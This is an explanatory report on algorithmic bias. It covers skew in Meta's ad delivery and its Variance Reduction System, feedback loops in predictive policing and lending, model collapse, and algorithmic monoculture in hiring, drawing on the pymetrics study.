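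In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger Black share than the public college's ad did, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. The skew grew when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which showed students' faces, rising from 7 to 11 percentage points in one Strayer comparison. They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for an ad for one of them, DeVry University, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad.

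Market forces could explain some of these differences, although Imana and colleagues conclude that they cannot because they affect both ads equally. If rivals' ads were worth 2.2 cents for white users and 1.8 cents for Black users, an ad worth 2.5 cents for everyone would reach both groups, but an ad worth 2 cents for everyone would reach only Black users. The audiences would differ by race even though the software predicted no racial difference in interest. Equal budgets probably limit this effect, since automatic bidding can raise an ad's bids when it is underspending. The skew also grew once faces appeared, which suggests that content mattered. Still, the experiments are stronger evidence that delivery was unequal than of why it was.

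### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the first federal case under that law to challenge algorithmic bias. The suit challenged two targeting tools and the way Meta delivered ads. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms used information related to users' sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to them. If so, market forces were not the only cause of the skew in ad delivery.

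Meta settled at once, agreeing to pay a penalty of $115,054, give up one of the tools for housing ads and build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the system went live for American housing ads in January 2023, and Meta extended it to employment and credit ads that October.

For each ad, the system compares two shares of *impressions*, or individual showings of an ad. The *eligible ratio* is a group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that went to the ad's eligible audience in the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

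variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Roughly a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. For race, the formula covers four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other). Meta estimates each person's race from surname and location, which adds errors.

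Once an ad has run long enough to measure, the system starts using a multiplier to raise or lower its bids. In the job-ad example, where rivals' ads were worth 1.8 cents, raising the bid by 30% in auctions for women would lift the ad's value from 1.5 cents to 1.95, enough to win those auctions. The software chooses whether to raise or lower a bid using a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figures, without receiving the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. The auction formula still includes predicted clicks, and the multiplier works against their effects.

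The settlement did not require every ad to comply. It set the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Variance limit | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, within 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

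A 10% limit is lenient when a group is small. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions, an ad that no Black user sees has a variance of exactly 10%, which is within the limit. That ad would exceed the 5% limit, but 39% of the larger ads are allowed to do so.

The baseline is also open to question because it depends on how Meta distributed ads in the past. If a group received few ads last month, its eligible ratio is small this month, and that small ratio becomes the system's target. Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn argues that goals for fair delivery should not depend on earlier delivery (Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

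The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta pays as an outside reviewer, verified during 2023 that Meta was meeting its targets. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, so it can find arithmetic errors but has little means of checking the totals.

### What outsiders found when they tested it

For their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues used labels to run the same ad with the system on and off. For instance, they ran an ad for a hair product once with no label and once with a "housing" label, which switches the system on. They could not use real housing ads for the comparison because those must carry the label. They ran 36 pairs, using six different ads, at $20 an ad for 24 hours.

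The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10% in all 18 labelled ones. The variance by gender needed less correction, as it was already within 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

The result for race is weaker than it looks because outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios. The researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the labelled ads. If those delivery ratios are similar, they will be close to their average whether or not that average matches the true eligible ratio. The test is therefore good evidence that the system pulls very different ads towards a common mix of viewers, but it cannot establish that this mix is the one the settlement prescribes.

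The findings on cost do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, the same money reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. The researchers looked more closely at the hair-product ad, which they had expected to skew towards Black women, and found that both groups lost viewers in four of its six comparisons when the system was on. This is *levelling down*, closing a gap by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. The settlement permits it because its terms do not prevent the total audience from shrinking.

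Equal delivery does not have to cost more. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For nearly every ad, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Ordinary advertisers mostly lack the data to do the same, and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta could split budgets for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, so the experiment shows only that Meta could usually have reached more people in each group for the same money.

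The settlement's measure is also a proxy, because it was meant to promote equal access to housing but counts impressions. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions. Measured against an even baseline, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman know about the flat. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead, which would close this loophole.

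Counting compliance ad by ad creates another loophole, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads that the researchers took from Meta's public library, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could exempt the largest 19% of its housing ads from the 10% racial limit, still meet the 81% target, and leave most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer was not required to check.

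The system had much less effect where no court required it. Without any label, 60–65% of the hair-product ad's audience was Black, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 55–60% under the employment and credit labels. That comparison rests on one ad and three audiences, so it is only suggestive. Meta has since replaced its credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, which American advertisers have had to use since 14 January 2025.

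Court oversight of the housing system was due to run until 27 June 2026. Three weeks after that date, Austin's page had no update later than December 2023 and did not mention the end of oversight, so advertisers and renters could not learn from it whether Meta would keep the system. Anyone with an advertising account can check by repeating the label test, which costs $40 for a pair of ads.

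## When the system's decisions become its next data

Meta based its standard for fair ad delivery on its own past deliveries, so an old skew could become part of that standard. This is a mild case of a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from or acts on. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where officers should patrol.

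PredPol, one of the first predictive policing products, divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and scores each one using only the type, time and place of past incidents. A new incident raises a box's score, and the effect then fades, as the risk of aftershocks does after an earthquake. Officers patrol the boxes with the highest scores. If they find offences there that nobody would otherwise have recorded, those boxes' scores rise again.

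### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) simplifies this process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball represents a past incident, and its colour shows the area. Every day a random draw decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The model assumes, generously to the police, that the officer finds crime at the true rate in both areas. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

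Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get 52.4% of the patrols (11 ÷ 21). The table shows a simplified version in which a force makes 1,000 patrols a month, splits them evenly at first and then divides each month's patrols according to the previous month's record.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | B's share of the record |
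|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 57.1% |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 | 75.8% |
| 36 | 34 | 966 | 3 | 106 | 96.9% |

The first month's record is accurate because both areas had the same number of patrols. The error begins in month 2, when B has more crime per patrol and more patrols, so its slightly higher crime rate counts twice. By month 36 the police have almost stopped visiting A, where crime is nearly as common as in B.

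Ensign and colleagues proved that the original urn, which keeps every ball, still sends all patrols to the area with more crime in the long run, however small the difference. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting record and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

The theorem establishes where the urn ends up but not how quickly, and when crime rates are close, an urn that keeps every ball changes very slowly. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and an even starting split, A's record would typically have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its original size before B held 90% of the balls. The shift in the table is faster because the force discards old records, as real forecasting software does. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn that loses 1% of its balls a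 day, using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. One area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

### Residents' reports and a correction

Residents report crimes wherever the officers happen to be, so their reports pull the record back towards the true ratio. But officers still add incidents only where they patrol, and the urn settles where the two effects balance. Write a and b for the crime rates in A and B, d for the weight on incidents that officers discover, and r for the weight on reports. A's long-run share of patrols, x, then satisfies:

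x = (d·a·x + r·a) ÷ (d·[a·x + b·(1 − x)] + r·[a + b])

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, B gets 53.6% of patrols, slightly above the correct 52.4%. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, B gets 62%. Reports remove most of the error in this example, though, as Ensign and colleagues stress, they cannot remove it entirely.

That depends on residents everywhere reporting the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated forecasts for Bogotá based only on victims' reports. The forecasts placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. Relying on reports can therefore stabilise a feedback loop while leaving its crime estimates wrong.

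Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover. The force keeps each incident from one area with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols. In month 12, for example, it would keep 26% of the 81 incidents in B and 74% of the 26 in A. That leaves about 21 in B and 19 in A, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. The force keeps all reports from residents. Because the filter changes only the inputs, a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

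In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. Starting the filter late makes the noise worse, because by month 36 it would keep only about 7 of 110 incidents. The filter also corrects only for where officers go. If they search harder or record more in one neighbourhood, it does not remove the resulting bias.

### Evidence from real patrols

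The best-known demonstration of the loop is also a simulation. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's drug-crime records into PredPol's algorithm (The Markup, 2021). The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar rates of drug use across races.

Semsar and colleagues' own simulation covered 300 days in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with older hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops, so going back to hot-spot maps would not get rid of the problem. PredPol had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios, and in some cases the drift was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. The researchers warn that PredPol amplified bias faster, but their detailed results are less clear, because maps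 based on the last month's crimes had the fastest-growing racial gap in police presence in five of the eight scenarios.

The main field trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 target boxes. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crime occurred in those boxes, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol.

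This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims usually report themselves, so the urn model would predict only a small effect. Days using the algorithm's maps and days using the analysts' maps also alternated within the same divisions, so a skew that built up in the crime records over several months could have influenced both sets of maps, and comparing them would have missed it. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offences policed at officers' discretion.

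*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to observing the loop itself. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol was forecasting, which moved the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30% of the average. But calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000, compared with an average of 0.49, perhaps because people are more willing to call when police are nearby.

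PredPol used both types of record, which affect later patrols in opposite ways. A patrol that deters burglars lowers the box's score and eventually sends officers elsewhere, whereas one that prompts more calls about gunshots raises the score. Jabri also found weaker evidence that patrols increased traffic incidents, which the software did not use. Even a loop that reduces later patrols can still leave a disparity. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the patrolled boxes, with no comparable fall for Black people. The jurisdiction did not track its cars, so Jabri knew where officers were told to go but not where they went.

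*AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments* (Han and Oh, 2025) linked analytical AI to 9.1% fewer arrests and a 3.1% lower Black share of arrests across 3,270 departments. That would be surprising if runaway loops were the norm. However, the paper's "analytical AI" category combines predictive policing with other crime analysis, and a department can make fewer arrests while still sending patrols to the wrong places. None of these field studies followed a forecast through repeated rounds of patrols and retraining, so nobody knows how often real loops run away. Researchers can no longer test this in Los Angeles, because its police stopped using PredPol in 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

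### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn, the true crime rates never change and only the record goes wrong. When patrols deter burglars, the crime rate itself changes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *performative prediction* for cases in which using a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ, and they judge the model by its average error on those data:

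performative risk(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), for cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose 5% of a lender's customers would default on an interest-free loan. The lender charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true risk. If it predicts 20%, then 15% default. It retrains on that result and predicts 15%, and 12.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved.

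A second group might have the same 5% starting risk but smaller savings, so that each predicted point adds three-quarters of a point to its risk. Its stable prediction would be 20%. Both groups' predictions would pass a calibration check because they match what happens, even though the groups differ only in how badly high interest rates hurt them.

### People the system never learns about

A lender can observe repayment only among the people it lends to. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. The core difficulty is that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it would replace (D’Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

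A lender's records can lack outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants, or 86%, would have repaid. A lender discovers its mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it rejects someone who would have repaid, and retraining on its own records cannot correct that second kind of error. A rival's records might correct it, unless the rival relies on the same software.

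The missing outcomes can also hide a disparity. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay, and the lender approves 80 from A and 40 from B, a gap of 40 percentage points. The lender sees repayment only for people it approved, so if it calculates approval rates from those people alone, the rate is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proved that this measure always shows a gap of zero.

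One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that this biases each group's estimate by the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among those rejected. If the lender rejects 40% of A and 80% of B, and the predictions understate repayment by 10 points among rejected people in both groups, its estimated repayment rates will be 4 points too low for A and 8 points too low for B. This creates a false gap of 4 points between the groups, even though the prediction errors are equal.

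The alternative is to approve some people to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on a firm's records of job applicants. Their algorithm gave what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus" to the candidates the firm knew least about. It would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 10% under human recruiters to 23%, whereas a conventional algorithm would have cut it to below 5%. The candidates chosen by either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. These results are estimates, because the researchers faced selective labels too and had to infer how candidates the firm never interviewed would have done. Exploration is riskier in lending, because a borrower who can't repay is left in debt.

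### Models trained on model output

Developers create a loop when they train new generative models on text or images that older models produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that rare content disappears first (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024).

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training images show members of a minority. A model learns that proportion perfectly and generates 1,000 new images at random, which become the only training data for the next model. One generation might contain 6 minority images, and the next model would then learn a share of 0.6%. If the number reaches zero, no later model can generate images of the group. The chance that this has happened is about 18% after 10 generations and 40% after 20. The same drift occurs in an urn with equal crime rates, and any tendency to favour typical images would speed it up.

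In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot tracked image models over successive generations. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the original dataset was unbiased. Choosing more representative training samples counteracted some of the harm.

Whether this happens outside the laboratory depends largely on what developers do with the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models deteriorated when generated data replaced the original data, but not when it was added to it. When the original human-made data is kept, it plays much the same role as residents' reports in the urn. Developers have good reason to keep it, so total replacement is an extreme case. But a model's average error can stay low while a group that makes up 1% of the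 data shrinks, and a developer would notice only by counting that group separately in each new training set.

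## When many employers use the same vendor's system

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can normally apply elsewhere, but another employer that uses the same screening software may repeat the mistake.

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that can either judge candidates themselves or use a single vendor's ranking. Two firms can each sensibly prefer the vendor's more accurate ranking and still hire weaker candidates overall than if both had used their own judgement, because two independent opinions contain more information than one.

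The market for hiring software is concentrated. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 the clients of one vendor, HireVue, included more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. Outsiders rarely see how such systems treat the same person at different employers, but Bommasani and colleagues obtained data showing this from another vendor, pymetrics.

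### From games to a recommendation

The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics shared the data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism and processing speed. One game, about popping balloons, measures willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, pymetrics collects the game records of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and of random people from its database. It trains the model to tell the two groups apart. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 receive a "recommend", and the rest a "do not recommend".

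On average, pymetrics marks 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". Employers make the final decision, but a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the ones marked this way. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count them as rejections, though they did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

The score measures how closely an applicant plays like the current staff, a proxy that may differ from how well the applicant would do the job. The model never receives a name or a race, but it can still favour one group if most of the staff come from that group and its members tend to play differently from other people. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she suspects something like this, and noted that caution about risk looks different in someone at the poverty line. She also said that the study contains no causal evidence.

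pymetrics was aware of the danger and tried to remove bias from each model it produced. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against unequal selection rates. The disparities below appeared in use all the same.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Bommasani and colleagues say that a position shows *adverse impact* on a group if its impact ratio is below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled applications from many employers and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. The new study's pooled results are consistent with that finding. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

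But nobody applies to a pool. The federal guidelines apply the rule job by job, and an invented example shows why this matters:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the combined figures pass comfortably. The warehouse model's more favourable results for Black applicants do not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

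When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found this:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
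| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use counts corrected for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce by chance. After this correction, 82 of the 772 positions the researchers could test (10.6%) show adverse impact on Black applicants. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the 10.6% as a share of all jobs in the dataset.

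Summaries have also confused applications with applicants. Lichtenberg's headline refers to over 25% of Black applicants, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which lists the researchers as contributors, gives 26%. In the paper, 25.9% is the share of *applications*, while 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. Many of them still received a recommendation. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, and 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded if they had done so at the rate of the most-favoured group.

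Those 11,513 applications are about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, so counting them as selected would raise the pooled Black selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate. This suggests something elsewhere in the data offset the shortfall. Only four positions show adverse impact on white applicants, so large reversals like the one at the invented warehouse job must be rare. The offset more likely came from small advantages at many positions, or from Black applicants applying more often to positions that recommended most people.

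Grouping positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. Among management jobs, for example, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 14.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants.

These shares rise further when the groups are also split by sex. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, which tends to be higher when there are more groups. Grouping applicants by sex alone showed little difference, with adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one.

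### What the missing data could change

Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants. The researchers excluded these applicants from the adverse impact analysis, along with positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race. As a result, they did not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, since some of the missing applicants must be Black or Asian. But the true share of positions could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those that agreed may differ from those that refused.

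The four-fifths rule is also only a benchmark, without legal force, for many of these positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and London was the most common city. Even where American law applies, adverse impact can start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built fairer models that served the employers equally well.

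The pooled audit would have missed the 82 positions whichever law applied. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, the official worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could follow that example and report a passing result to a client whose own position would fail if audited separately.

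### Turned down everywhere

*Systemic rejection* happens when every employer a person applies to rejects them. In the pymetrics data, it means the person was not recommended for any position. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

One cause is that at least 42 models served more than one employer. Few applicants applied to two employers that shared a model, but those who did got the same score twice. More often, the models differed but used the same data about the applicant. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game record for 330 days, and 12 of the games are common to all positions. If a bank's model and a manufacturer's model both reward quick reactions, one slow session will lower the applicant's score at both for most of a year.

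The figure for ten applications is based on few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 applied exactly ten times, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 applicants, of whom roughly 3,600 received no recommendation.

If the decisions were independent, each with a 41.8% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.418 to the tenth power, or about 0.016%. The observed rate of 4% is about 250 times that.

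That calculation is too crude, because some positions reject more applicants than others and people apply to different positions. Suppose half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 70% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 13.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%. But 2.8% of the first half would be rejected ten times in a row. That is 1.4% of all applicants, almost 90 times the crude figure, even though every decision was independent.

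Bommasani and colleagues avoid this error by using the positions each person actually chose. If s is the share of applicants that a position recommends, the expected rate for people who apply to k positions is:

baseline = average over applicants of (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Someone who applies to three positions that reject 70%, 50% and 20% of applicants has a 7% baseline chance of being rejected from all three. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than the baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

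The comparison of observed with expected failure comes from *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same baseline to other deployed systems and again found that models failed together more often than expected.

### Whether the vendor is to blame

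The baseline accounts for some positions being stricter than others, but not for some applicants being weaker than others. Suppose ten employers share no software, and each rejects the weakest tenth of applicants 90% of the time and everyone else 36.4% of the time, which again averages 41.8%. All ten would reject about 3.5% of applicants, close to the 4% in the pymetrics data. Employers who agree about which applicants are unsuitable can therefore produce nearly as much systemic rejection as a shared vendor.

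*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examines claims that language models agree too often when they answer exam questions. The agreement looked excessive against a baseline based only on each model's overall accuracy. When the baseline also accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

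Adding applicant quality to the pymetrics baseline would not be enough, however, if quality were estimated from pymetrics scores. Jo and colleagues also show that when all the models in a sample are similar, a question they all get wrong looks hard, and the results don't reveal the fault they share. In the same way, any applicant whom pymetrics models tend to reject would be counted as "weak", even if the models were at fault. The estimate would have to come from another source, such as how people perform once hired, and Bommasani and colleagues had no such measure. They acknowledge that this affects their finding on systemic rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

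They instead offer a comparison with an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The companies probably used a mixture of human and automated screening, with little reliance on any one vendor. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from no company, compared with the baseline's 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences from the baseline were consistent with chance.

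This comparison is weaker support than it seems. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants whom every employer would reject. Real applicants vary, and independent employers would probably agree about some of them. The comparison therefore shows that outcomes can look independent when applicant quality is held constant, but it was not held constant for the pymetrics applicants. It is still well established that one person's results at different pymetrics clients are correlated, but it is unknown how much less correlated they would be with several vendors.

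### Running every applicant through every model

A pymetrics model always gives the same output for the same game record, so the researchers could examine how applicants would have fared if they had applied more widely. pymetrics ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939 of them.

All 939 applicants received a recommendation from at least one model. The least successful received 52 recommendations, about 11% of the possible total. The people who failed everywhere they actually applied had therefore applied to too few positions or to the wrong ones.

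Nobody can apply for 495 jobs, though, and most people would not want to. The researchers therefore narrowed each person's list to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. The lists averaged 145 models, compared with the 1.23 people had actually faced. The researchers then drew models at random from each list. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

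The figure of 25 is an average, so unlucky applicants would need more. If the applicant with 52 recommendations tried 25 of the 495 models at random, the chance of getting no recommendation would still be about 6%. A recommendation only leads to consideration by a recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

### Whether a shared ranking leaves more people jobless

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the danger, because a firm with a vacancy usually fills it. Suppose two firms share a ranking that puts Ann first, Ben second and Cal third. The first firm hires Ann. The second then hires Ben, even though the first passed him over, and Cal is left without a job. If the firms had used different rankings, someone else might have missed out, but it would still have been one person.

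*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) makes the general argument. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. When many firms assess candidates separately, a strong candidate who gets an unlucky score at one firm will probably do well at another. When the firms share an assessment, an unlucky score counts at all of them. But people who score well on it get offers from every firm and can take the job they like best.

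This does not contradict the pymetrics figures, because being recommended does not mean being hired. Suppose two employers each recommend 50 of the same 100 applicants and then hire one. If they share a model, 50 people receive no recommendation, compared with about 25 if their models are independent. The shared model roughly doubles systemic rejection at the screening stage, but it does not add to unemployment, because two people get jobs and 98 do not in both cases.

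The reply therefore bears on how much systemic rejection matters, and it is a persuasive argument against the idea that a dominant vendor must raise unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan add that passing the first screen is worth little to someone who never gets the job or even an interview. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, disagrees, and argues elsewhere that only people whose applications reach a human have had a chance at the job.

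The argument is less reassuring about who goes without work and for how long. Long unemployment does more damage than short unemployment, so it matters whether the same people are rejected each time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. But neither changes a pymetrics score, which depends on games that an applicant cannot replay for 330 days.

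Vacancies may also go unfilled when firms all interview the same top scorers, because each candidate can accept only one offer. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study this congestion in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. Hedden and Raghavan accept unfilled vacancies as a small caveat to their assumption that the number of jobs is fixed.

The reply does not affect the finding on adverse impact. If a model recommends Black applicants for a finance job at two-thirds of the rate for white applicants, they are at a disadvantage for that job however many people find work overall. Peng and Garg say explicitly that their results do not address racial or other biases that a shared algorithm might spread. Hedden and Raghavan discuss whether monoculture makes it more likely that an entire group ends up jobless, and conclude that it depends on the algorithms. But a group can face a large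 disparity even when many of its members have jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan find exclusion a less compelling objection than the risk that employers sharing a system may never discover its mistakes. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms that started with separate information did better at finding the best candidates than firms that all started with the same information, even though every firm learned how all the hires turned out. Pooling the separate information into one shared system produced still better hires, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would be practical. More simply, an employer that uses a common vendor can follow Bana's recommendation to let a random selection of applicants past the first screen, whatever their scores, and see how they fare.

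## When several AI agents decide together

The employers that used pymetrics shared a vendor, but their models never exchanged information. In some newer systems, several *agents* (language models that each carry out a task) read one another's answers and make a joint decision. Developers hope the agents will correct each other's mistakes.

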